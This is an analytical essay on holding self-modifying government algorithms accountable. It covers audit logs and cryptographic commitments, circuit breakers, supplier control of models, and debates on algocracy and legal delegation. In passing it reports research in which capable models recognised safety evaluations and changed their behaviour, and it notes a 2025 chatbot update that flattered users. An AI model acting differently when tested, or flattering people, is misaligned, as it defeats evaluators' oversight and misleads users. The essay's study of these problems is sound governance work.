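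*Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, an undated draft by McCubbins, starts from the familiar problems that sanctions do not work on an algorithm and that publishing its code may explain little. McCubbins therefore wants to regulate the computing environment in which agencies build and run their algorithms.

An overseeing agency would keep a store of vetted software components and a library of policies written as code. A program called the policy runner would check each job against the policies and block any that broke them, for instance by combining two kinds of sensitive data that should not be in the same model. The environment would record where each dataset came from and keep copies of the data and code so that investigators could rerun the whole process.

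A policy that blocks any version lacking the regulator's approval could make validation much harder to evade. An algorithm could keep producing new versions of itself, but none would take effect until someone outside the agency approved it. The same policy would cover every agency in the environment, whereas a court usually deals with one system at a time.

However, McCubbins gives his overseeing agency too many jobs. It would maintain the shared software, regulate the goals that other agencies set, rerun disputed decisions and interpret the results. If a faulty component from its store had caused the wrong decisions, the agency would be investigating itself. An auditor who answers to parliament should hold the copies and rerun the decisions.

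McCubbins notes that policymakers can stack procedures in favour of the interests they prefer, and code could do this less visibly than a statute, so legislators would need to publish the policy library and debate it like other rules. McCubbins also expects the overseeing agency to need specialised staff on higher salaries than government usually pays, and thinks it would struggle to keep up with the agencies' use of AI.

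### Harms that no single complaint reveals

Fire-alarm oversight doesn't work if the people affected, like the honest claimants in district A, cannot tell that anything is wrong. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the totals for A and B.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that holding individual decision-makers to account is necessary but misses harms that may come from what a system does overall. People can, at least in principle, appeal against one person's decision. In Kentucky, for example, an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud was eventually withdrawn, but the automation of social work and the resulting loss of skill remained, and no individual appeal could have reversed them.

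Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets out a "weak" form of democratic control, which covers only the government's own systems. Under it, the public must know that each system exists and what it is for. A specific law must authorise each system, so that an agency cannot acquire predictive software as casually as a word processor. An authority independent of the executive must supervise it. Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of their algorithms, but he found that many entries lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

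He takes the idea of an independent supervisor from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government. Taiwan adopted a version, the Control Yuan, which can impeach and censure officials, conduct audits and impose corrective measures. An equivalent for AI could stop a system, restrict where an agency uses it or, within fixed limits, change how developers build it. Few countries will amend their constitutions for this, so he suggests an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be removed only for good cause. In the United States, Supreme Court decisions such as Seila Law, which strengthened the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies, make it difficult to protect board members in this way.

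The "strong" form extends democratic control to private systems. A national citizens' assembly would decide the broad purposes for which anyone may use AI. Other bodies would set rules for particular sectors. In elderly care, for example, residents, carers, staff and care home owners would have seats. Their decisions would be binding. Bogiatzis-Gibbons expects these citizens to decide which values a system should embody and to question competing experts about its effects, but not to choose accuracy metrics. He answers critics who fear that assemblies would undermine parliaments by arguing that a parliament can give an assembly a statutory mandate and limit its purpose or duration.

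The weak form seems more useful for an algorithm that keeps changing, because it gives a permanent body the duty to examine aggregate results. An assembly that meets at intervals could reconsider whether catching fraud is worth the intrusion, but it would not notice an 80–20 split in its second month. Collective oversight does not replace individual oversight, however. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract because of an automated score, needed an answer about her own case, which an audit of average scores would not have given her.

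### Checking a version that no longer runs

An auditor may arrive long after the algorithm has replaced the rule she wants to examine. Suppose a claimant complains in September that the algorithm chose her for inspection on 3 March. The auditor can check this if the agency has kept suitable records:

1. Before a version goes into use, the agency stores a snapshot of its code, weights, settings and memory.
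2. The agency calculates a fingerprint of the snapshot and sends it to the auditor immediately. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string.
3. With each decision, the agency logs the version used, the claimant's data, any random numbers and the result.
4. In September, the auditor obtains the March snapshot and checks that its fingerprint matches the one she received. She then runs it on the logged data and compares the result with the original decision.

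If the agency hands over a more acceptable rule than the one it stored, the fingerprints will not match. Each record can also contain the fingerprint of the record before it, so altering or deleting an old record changes every later fingerprint. The fingerprint of record *t* is h(t) = H(record t, h(t−1)), where H is the standard function.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) develops the legal and technical case for methods like these. The paper calls the goal procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed its rule beforehand and applied it to everyone. One of its examples is the American lottery for immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department cancelled a draw because a programming error had picked over 90% of the winners from people who applied on the first two days. The paper describes how the department could let applicants verify a draw without publishing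 everyone's data.

Their method relies on a cryptographic commitment. The authority combines its rule with a secret random string and publishes the fingerprint of both. Nobody can read the rule from the fingerprint, and the authority cannot change the rule later without detection. The random string prevents people from guessing the rule when there are few possibilities. The benefits agency can divide 100 inspections between two districts in only 101 ways, so without the string a fraudster could fingerprint all 101 and see which one matched the published fingerprint.

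For a self-modifying algorithm, the auditor also has to check the changes. She can take one version, run the update on the new data that the agency logged, and see whether it produces the next version. This method also saves storage when the model changes often. A model with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes, so nightly snapshots would fill only 730 gigabytes a year, but if the model changed after each of 10,000 cases a day, saving every version would fill 20,000 gigabytes a day. The agency could instead keep one snapshot a day and a log from which the auditor rebuilds the versions in between.

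Replaying a decision does not always produce the same result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same question 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server grouped requests into batches of different sizes, which changed the order of some calculations and therefore the rounding. After they rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. An agency that wants replayable decisions has to plan for this when it buys the system.

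Suppliers often refuse to show anyone their models' weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can show, without revealing the model, that the model it committed to produced a given output. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. That would be too slow for every decision in a busy office, but an agency could ask for proofs only in disputed cases. A proof for a simple scoring formula would need far less computation.

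All these methods check whether the agency followed its rule. McCubbins complains that proofs about a program can miss the earlier cleaning and merging of data, where many errors arise. If the agency wrongly recorded that a claimant lives with a partner, the replay will reproduce the mistake and still confirm that the algorithm correctly applied the 80–20 rule. Fingerprints also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers created two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a function that was once standard, so an agency that keeps records for decades must occasionally fingerprint them again with a newer function.

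### Halting a market

A finding made six months after a harm comes too late for the people harmed. Stock exchanges respond faster by using circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically when prices fall too far. Programs place a large share of orders without a person approving each one, and a trading firm cannot override the halt. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. The exchanges propose the thresholds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them.

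The present thresholds depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

These thresholds were set after several mistakes. The original breakers were triggered by falls measured in points on the Dow Jones index. In 1988 the lowest threshold, 250 points, was about 12% of the index. By 27 October 1997 it was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only 4.5%. The breakers fired twice that afternoon and closed the market early, though the Dow fell only about 7% that day. The following year the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest of which was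 10%.

That threshold turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow was briefly down about 9% in a sudden crash, and the market-wide breaker did not fire. A Chicago futures exchange's own automatic pause stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Regulators later approved the present thresholds. The 7% breaker fired on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and the index did not go on to trigger the 13% breaker on any of those days.

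In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell after the first halt because they expected the market to close. Regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days.

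Circuit breakers are attractive for self-modifying algorithms because nobody has to understand the algorithm to stop it. The benefits agency could have one too. If the two districts have equal numbers of claims, a legislature might order a halt whenever inspectors visit more than twice as many honest claimants in one district as in the other. The ratio was 1.5 in the first month and 4 in the second, so the algorithm would stop after two months.

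A market can close for fifteen minutes with little harm, but a benefits agency has to keep paying benefits and investigating fraud. The law should therefore specify what the agency does during a halt, such as going back to the last approved split or choosing claims at random. Without a fallback, officials can always argue that stopping would do more harm than carrying on. The Chinese case also suggests testing a threshold on past data before relying on it, and the American one shows that someone has to revise it as conditions change.

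### Suppliers who can change the model

Dividing power among public bodies achieves less if a private company can alter the algorithm for all of them. Many agencies rent a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so they cannot store a snapshot of it. Bain, a consultancy, lists "a model changed without notice" among the weaknesses an organisation inherits from its suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of an organisation's AI agents may share one underlying model, so one flaw can affect them all. If five departments obtained separate approvals for agents that share a model, the supplier could still change all five agents overnight.

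OpenAI provided a mild example in April 2025, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT and users found that the model had begun to flatter them. OpenAI (2025) recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because other tests looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The correction was quick and fairly candid, but the same company had set the aim, approved the change, judged the complaints and ordered the halt.

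A government can regain some of these powers by contract. It can insist on a fixed version, advance notice of changes and the right to keep the old version until its regulator has tested the new one. The supplier could deposit a copy with the auditor or a trusted third party, so replays remain possible after the version is retired. Suppliers will object that old versions are costly to maintain and that security repairs cannot wait. The contract could let them make urgent repairs at once if they notify the auditor, with each repair lapsing after 30 days unless it is approved.

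The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, requires an AI review of every new technology purchase that involves AI. An update to a model that the agency already rents may not count as a new purchase, so an agency adopting the template should state that updates also need review. The agency should also keep the records itself. An article in CDO Magazine advises state governments against leaving controls inside suppliers' consoles, because that arrangement will fail when someone files a freedom of information request.

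Some AI companies have created rules and checks for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains how OpenAI reorganised the spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Because the spec is published, an accountability forum such as a parliamentary committee can compare it with what a model did. But OpenAI writes the spec and can change it, and a government that buys the model gives its instructions within boundaries that no legislature approved.

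Anthropic has divided power within the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a holding company with a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

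This is a real check, since the people who choose most of the directors have no shares whose price they might want to protect. It may also shield the company from investors who want faster growth at the expense of safety. But voters choose neither the trustees nor the founders and cannot remove them. In Bovens's terms, the board answers to a forum that does not itself answer to the public. Public control therefore has to come from laws, regulators and government contracts. Putting the company under a minister would not solve the problem, because the executive would then control both the model and the agencies that use it.

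### Guidance for government agents

In 2026 officials began to plan for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of government officials says that a person sets the goal and the boundaries but doesn't direct each step. The members agree that these systems could bring real value, but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

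More practical advice comes from Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a guide published by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. It has four principles:

- Define a clear purpose and measure success.
- Provide oversight and ownership.
- Minimise known risks.
- Create an accessible audit trail.

The guide's governance section includes a review path for different types of change, so a later modification gets its own review. Agencies applying it to a self-modifying agent would have to decide which path an automatic change follows and who outside the development team can refuse it. Cressman calls the recommendations goals to strive for. A team that cannot meet one should record what it has left out and why, and plan to close the gap. That record would be a good starting point for an auditor.

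The guide is for people who build agents, and Cressman says it is not for an organisation that simply buys a general chatbot for its staff. A US government website lists the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026) for agencies that run Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash welfare programme, and suggests using the playbook to work out where human review remains essential.

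Other guidance focuses on who is in charge. The American Planning Association warns planners that errors may spread faster when agents adapt over time, and tells them to define which decisions stay with people and how staff can override the agent. CDO Magazine's article recommends assigning responsibility to a role in the personnel system, so that somebody still holds it when an employee leaves. It also recommends matching the amount of review to the consequences, so an agent that summarises published minutes would need less review than one that proposes changing someone's eligibility.

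None of this yet divides power over the algorithm. Most of the advice is about how a single agency should organise itself, and an internal reviewer still works for the head of the agency. According to Nava, a government contractor, the risk then falls on caseworkers and clients. A caseworker who uses an agent to help someone apply for benefits is responsible for what the agent does, while the client bears the consequences. If a supplier's update causes an error, the caseworker is responsible for a change that she neither made nor knew about.

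### More bodies, more hands

Dividing power among six institutions can also make it harder to find out who is responsible for a failure, which is known as the problem of many hands. The agency might say that the regulator approved the new version, the regulator might say that the legislature chose the aim, and the legislature might say that the auditor gave no warning.

Clear duties help show who is responsible when power is divided. If the law makes the regulator responsible for the test's pass mark and the agency responsible for the data it logged, a committee can question each about its own duty. It can then use the auditor's records to check whether the test was too weak or the data were wrong. If one agency held every power, the committee would know more easily whom to hold responsible, but it would find that agency harder to question because nobody outside it would have those records.

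The expense is harder to avoid. A national tax authority can afford separate people to approve, audit and halt its algorithms, but a town with 40 employees can't. It could share an auditor and a regulator with its neighbours, or use a fixed program that needs much less supervision. If it can afford neither, it should probably leave the decision to its staff.

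## The dispute over whether such decisions should be delegated at all

A town that cannot afford to supervise an algorithm has a practical reason to leave decisions to its staff. Some writers think that even a state that can afford auditors and regulators should hesitate to delegate decisions to one, because its citizens would lose something that supervision cannot restore. Others reply that governments have always delegated decisions to systems that few people understand, and that software could prove easier to control than officials.

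### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher makes the doubters' case in detail in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. His worry differs from the responsibility gap, because citizens might have no idea how an algorithm decided even if a minister answered for every harm it did. He also isn't concerned here with machines seizing power or authorities collecting data in secret.

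His model is an argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, which the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it. If good results make a decision procedure legitimate, and some people are better than others at getting good results, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund objects that a procedure must also be justifiable to the people it binds, in terms they can understand. Danaher thinks the objection applies at least as strongly when the better judge is a computer system:

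1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated goods end up side by side. The workers know what the system is for, and it wastes less space than a human filing scheme, but they can now find items only by following a route that the algorithm plots. Danaher fears that public administration will gradually come to depend on algorithms in the same way, starting with systems simple enough to understand.

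He gives three reasons why this would be hard to prevent. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm usually depends on several older ones. Self-modification adds a fourth, because what a citizen learns about the rule may be out of date by the time she objects to it.

The argument depends most on its first premise, and especially on how much comprehension that premise requires. Danaher says it would not be enough for a tax authority to tell the public that its algorithm picks out the people most likely to evade tax. If the state is to treat citizens as equals while coercing them, they must be able to scrutinise the factors the system uses, though not every technical detail. Someone who thought the general description was enough could accept the first premise and reject the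 conclusion, because most algorithms would meet that standard.

The premise also seems stronger than Danaher's own theory of legitimacy allows. He holds that legitimacy depends on both good procedures and good results, which sometimes have to be traded against each other. On that view, comprehension is valuable, but an authority may give it up for a large enough benefit. The premise instead makes comprehension compulsory. The argument works better as a description of a drawback, and Danaher treats it that way when he asks what to do.

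### Resisting and accommodating

One response is to stop using such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology is everywhere, but his main objection is that it would be wrong to give up the benefits. The systems could help understaffed tax agencies find evasion that officials miss, and help electricity grids make better use of renewable power. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation may protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, but does not endorse it because programmers can build their own prejudices into the software.

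The other response is to keep the systems and find some way for people to go on understanding them. Danaher considers several proposals:

- Human review fails if nobody can interpret the algorithm. If experts can, everyone else has to take their word for it, which brings back epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants that improve human thinking might lift more people to the level of today's cleverest, but that level is still far too low for datasets with billions of components.
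- Citizens could use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. This would give them more data without helping them understand it.
- Everyone could have a personal software assistant to interpret the state's algorithms. Danaher points to the mixed teams of people and computers that were then playing the best chess. Strong human players could be a handicap, because they second-guessed the computer too often. An assistant that works best when its owner defers to it would not restore much understanding.

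Danaher concludes that the best hope is some combination of compulsory review and human enhancement, and admits that this is a rather pessimistic result.

People already rely on experts to explain the decisions that affect them. Danaher replies that this is a compromise nobody should cherish, which is a significant concession. Few citizens could explain how their pension is calculated, so if legitimacy requires citizens to understand the rules, much of existing government fell short before anyone automated it.

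### When overseers cannot judge

Tony Rost, who directs an institute in Portland, Oregon, that studies the governance of advanced AI, focuses on the people in charge of oversight rather than ordinary citizens. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, one of two papers he published on the subject in April 2026, Rost argues that theories of government assume roughly equal minds among those who govern and those they govern, which he calls "cognitive comparability".

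Legislators can delegate monetary policy to a central bank that knows more about it than they do and still hold the bank accountable. With help from staff economists, they can see whether it is meeting its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a different one. If the bank hides its reasoning, they can still check its results against the target and replace the governor.

Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited mandate that people can formally revoke, and tests it against six conditions drawn mostly from political theory. It fails four of them because of the arrangement itself. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, but he thinks political philosophers would need new theories to address the other two. The checks on the system would also fail together, because hearing its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all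 require someone who can evaluate it.

An obvious objection is that Rost's result is rigged, because he applies conditions from democratic theory to a system he defined as far cleverer than any human. He answers that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the test can be passed, but the superintelligent system still fails on comprehension largely because of how he defined it.

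The second paper is more useful for present purposes because it deals with arrangements that exist. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six of them on the same six conditions:

- Legitimacy: the people bound by decisions receive reasons they could accept.
- Accountability: the three stages in Bovens's definition all work.
- Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop the system.
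- Non-domination: the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well.
- Resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

| Condition | Sentencing software in US states | FDA rules for AI devices | EU AI Act | International nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
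|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
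| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The table orders systems from left to right, roughly from the easiest for overseers to evaluate to the hardest. It includes nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a model for overseeing AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but no equivalent count exists for what an AI model can do.

Rost's main finding is that disclosure helps only with some kinds of opacity. COMPAS, the program that informs American bail and sentencing decisions, is a fairly simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so a law forcing the company to reveal it would solve most of the problem. The UK institute tests the most capable models, and Rost cites research in which such models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. An evaluator could have every weight and training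 log and still not know what such a model would do outside the test. Disclosure also achieves little when a company writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, as under the voluntary commitments, because nobody outside the company can act on what it discloses.

He acknowledges that the person who devised the framework also gave all the ratings, and that six cases are too few to establish a cause. His main worry is that the most capable systems also have the newest and weakest institutions around them, so he can't tell from the ratings whether capability or poor design is to blame. The FDA regulates more sophisticated software than the sentencing courts do and scores much better.

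Rost also suggests that legitimacy and non-domination suffer first as systems become more capable, because both depend on people understanding what is going on. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the table supports it only weakly. Leaving out the nuclear inspections, legitimacy and non-domination fall short in four of five arrangements, while accountability and resilience fall short in three. A second rater could erase that difference by changing one or two entries.

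Disclosure would work at the benefits agency with two districts because its algorithm cannot detect when it is being audited. Rost's strongest objection applies instead to agencies that delegate decisions to AI agents built on the most capable models.

### Bureaucracies as algorithms

The sociologist James Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, thinks the doubters are wrong to single out automated systems, because a bureaucracy is already an algorithm in which officials take in facts and apply rules step by step. In his view, automation merely removes the officials and the paper. Both kinds of system contain biases that tend to serve elites, and both need transparency and democratic oversight that individual citizens are badly placed to provide. If he is right, a claimant facing a large ministry never had the understanding that Danaher fears people will lose.

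Hughes thinks automation can make government fairer as well as cheaper. For example, he cites a program that selected job candidates from 50,000 applicants and picked 26% more African Americans and Hispanics than human recruiters did. He concedes that sentencing software has done less well, because its data reflect a racist society. The same techniques let an authoritarian state score and monitor its whole population, but he blames the government for that, not the technology.

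Hughes proposes automating oversight too. Helsinki's city council publishes its decisions in a form that software can read, and an app tells residents about the ones that matter to them. By 2016 a chatbot had helped drivers in London and New York overturn 160,000 parking tickets. Hughes expects that citizens will eventually connect their brains to computers to keep up with the state. He cites Danaher in support, although Danaher found this remedy too speculative to rely on.

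The comparison with bureaucracy is fair for fixed programs but makes self-modifying ones seem more accountable than they are. When a ministry changes how it treats claimants, it usually issues a dated, signed circular, and a member of parliament can ask for a copy. The chatbot likewise depended on parking rules that were public and stayed the same long enough to argue about. It would be much less useful to someone whose benefits depended on an unpublished rule that changed every week.

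### The legal case for delegation

American lawyers have asked the narrower question of whether the law allows an agency to let an algorithm make its rules or decide its cases. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, conclude that the law generally does.

The first obstacle to such delegation is that the US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may delegate some of it to an agency, but only with an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have accepted principles as vague as the public interest. An algorithm cannot run without a goal in mathematical form, so Coglianese and Lehr think delegating to one would pass this test easily. Courts are more suspicious of delegation to private companies, because companies have interests of their own. An algorithm has no such interests, and officials can reject its output or switch it off.

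Some defenders of delegation compare the algorithm to a measuring instrument. A federal court allowed the communications regulator to use a private firm's audience figures to apply its limits on radio station ownership, because the regulator still decided what served the public interest. Similarly, an official who uses a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish has not given the thermometer any power.

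The second obstacle is due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes away something such as a benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a better procedure would place on the government. The Court allowed officials to stop disability payments without a prior hearing, partly because appeals reversed only 3.3% of such decisions. Another court tolerated an error rate of 4.4%, while a rate of 74.6% was far too high. There is no clear line between these figures. One court called 18.96% a slight risk, and a dissenting justice in a different case called 11.67% a high one.

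Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to accept an algorithm that is wrong less than 5% of the time. They point out that reversal rates understate the number of mistakes, since many people never appeal, so the procedures that algorithms would replace are probably worse than they look.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further, suggesting that algorithms might be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". The idea has some appeal because a caseworker who dislikes a new policy can quietly apply it as little as possible, whereas a program optimizes for whatever goal its owners gave it.

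But the argument relies on people setting the goal. Coglianese and Lehr say explicitly that algorithms do not choose their own objectives. Under Gong and colleagues' definition of recursive development, a system may alter the procedure that evaluates its own changes, so it might no longer follow the principle the legislature laid down. The comparison with a thermometer also fails when an algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions, because a thermometer does not change what it measures. The benefits agency's algorithm, for example, finds more fraud in district A because it sends more inspectors there.

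Part of the legal analysis is also out of date. In 2017 courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and Coglianese and Lehr expected this to help agencies that wanted to use machine learning. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency would now need a firmer basis in its statute.

Coglianese and Lehr do not claim that something is wise just because it is lawful. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they add that agencies should try to preserve ways for officials to engage empathically with the public (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017).

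### A learned rule that won elections

If people would vote for an algorithm's rule, it might matter less that no person wrote it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested whether they would in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. The team, most of whom worked at DeepMind, recruited thousands of people online in Britain and the United States to play a game for real money.

Four players receive coins every round; one always gets ten, and the other three may get fewer. Each player decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a "referee" divides it among them. The dispute is over how to divide it, and the researchers compared three traditional rules. In an invented round that illustrates how the rules differ, the players contribute 12 coins in total, so the fund grows to 19.2.

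| Player | Coins received | Coins contributed | Equal shares | By coins contributed | By fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 10 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Two generous players, each | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Free rider | 4 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

To find a rule that people would like better, the team first recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. A reinforcement learning system then tried ways of dividing the fund and adjusted itself to win the imitation players' votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

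In the final experiments, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a few more paid rounds. The learned rule won 513 of 776 votes against equal shares, 450 of 740 against division by coins contributed, and 951 of 1,744 against division by fraction. But in the most unequal groups, where the other three players received only two or four coins each, it got 47.4% of the vote against division by fraction, which is too close to half to show which rule players preferred.

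The team also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the algorithm.

The winning rule was mostly a version of division by fraction, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It did not use information from earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw all of it as a simple chart. The rule is a counterexample to Danaher's second premise because an algorithm discovered it and people could still read it.

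A rule can win these votes without having the authority to govern. The players chose between two rules that somebody else had presented, with at most £8 at stake over the whole session. They could not amend the winning rule, question the people who built it or vote it out later. They also voted on a finished rule, because the learning took place between experiments. Had the referee kept revising itself after the vote, the players would have been governed by a rule they had not approved.

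Majorities can treat minorities badly, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They trained another version of the referee on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players. Although they were the majority, it lost the vote because the richer player stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. The richer player could protect herself by keeping her coins, but a claimant whom most voters would be happy to see inspected every month has nothing comparable to withhold.

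The researchers deny that their results support "AI government". They present the method as a way to design policies, and elected representatives would decide whether to carry them out. Related work has since given the public a say at an earlier stage. Rost mentions research in which principles drawn up through public deliberation guided an AI model's behaviour as effectively as principles written by experts did.

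### Who has to understand?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that algorithms can improve some public decisions, but they disagree about who must understand a decision for it to be legitimate. Danaher thinks citizens must. Rost agrees about legitimacy, but thinks accountability depends on competent overseers. Hughes also wants citizens to follow the decisions, but would let their software do much of that work. Lazar's duty of explanation is less demanding, since an authority may sometimes fulfil it by explaining a decision privately to the public's representatives. Coglianese and Lehr expect officials to know the algorithm's goal and error rate, but do not require anyone to know how it gets from the data to the decision.

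Danaher's standard would require that a claimant in district A be able to find out that the benefits agency's algorithm counts cases but not visits, and to argue about it. The intermediate view would require only that a parliamentary committee and its auditor be able to do so. If nobody has to understand the rule, the agency need only show that it set a lawful target and that the algorithm meets it, a test the 80–20 split passes.

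I think the case for not requiring anyone to understand an algorithm is strongest where people set the goal and can check the results independently. That is true of reading handwritten postcodes but not of choosing whom to inspect. Danaher's standard is attractive, but much of the tax code would fail it along with the algorithms. The intermediate standard is harder to give up, because if even a committee with expert help can't find out which rule an agency is applying, nobody whom voters can remove is really choosing that rule. It may also become the hardest standard to meet. A parliament can hire a statistician to read a formula, but it may have trouble hiring anyone who can reliably test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

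## Can a changing algorithm explain its decisions truthfully?

A duty to explain decisions is worth little if the explanations are false. When an algorithm refuses someone, its operator may misstate the reason, or give an accurate reason that is useless by the time the person acts on it because the algorithm has changed.

These failures matter to people with different aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from recourse, the usual term for advice on getting a better decision next time. To contest her refusal, CK, the Austrian who wanted a phone contract, needed an accurate account of the version that had scored her. To reapply six months later, she would have needed to know what the version running then would accept, which nobody at the credit agency could have told her if the algorithm kept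 revising itself.

### Advice that expires

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores 6 or more. Each missed payment in the past three years adds 2 points and each house move adds 1. An applicant with two missed payments and three moves scores 7. The lender correctly tells her that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 5 and been accepted. She waits until the older missed payment drops off her record. By then, an update has changed the scoring so that a missed payment adds 1 point and a move adds 2. She reapplies with one missed payment and three moves, scores 7 and is refused again.

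| Record | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments, three moves (her first application) | 7, refused | 8, refused |
| One missed payment, three moves (the lender's advice) | 5, accepted | 7, refused |
| One missed payment, two moves | 4, accepted | 5, accepted |

The lender's explanation was true, and it would have helped her contest the refusal if one of the missed payments had been a clerical error. It failed only as advice, because following it lowered her score under the new rule from 8 to 7, which was not enough. The record in the last row passes under both rules, but to reach it she would have had to change two things instead of one.

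Ferrario and Loi (2020) named such cases in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*. They point out that work on counterfactual explanations usually assumes a stable model, although most organisations retrain theirs.

### How often retraining breaks the advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju made the first attempt to measure the problem in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020). They trained a model on one set of data and generated advice for everyone it turned down. Then they trained a second model of the same type on newer or different data and counted how often it would refuse someone who had followed the advice. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the original and corrected versions of a set of German credit records.

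The failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the data, the type of model and the method of generating advice. Advice could fail even when retraining made a model more accurate. On the bail data, retraining raised the accuracy of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as the lender's rule does, from 94% to 95.4%, yet more than 96% of its advice failed.

Advice can fail when the algorithm changes, partly because the standard method looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision, which leaves people only just past the threshold. Rawal and colleagues calculate how much advice fails for two models with straight, parallel boundaries between acceptance and refusal. If the second boundary lies a distance δ beyond the first, and the margins by which advice clears the first boundary follow an exponential distribution with average 1/ρ, the share of advice that fails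 is 1 − e^(−ρδ). About 10% of the advice fails if the boundary moves by a tenth of the average margin, and 63% fails if it moves by the whole average margin.

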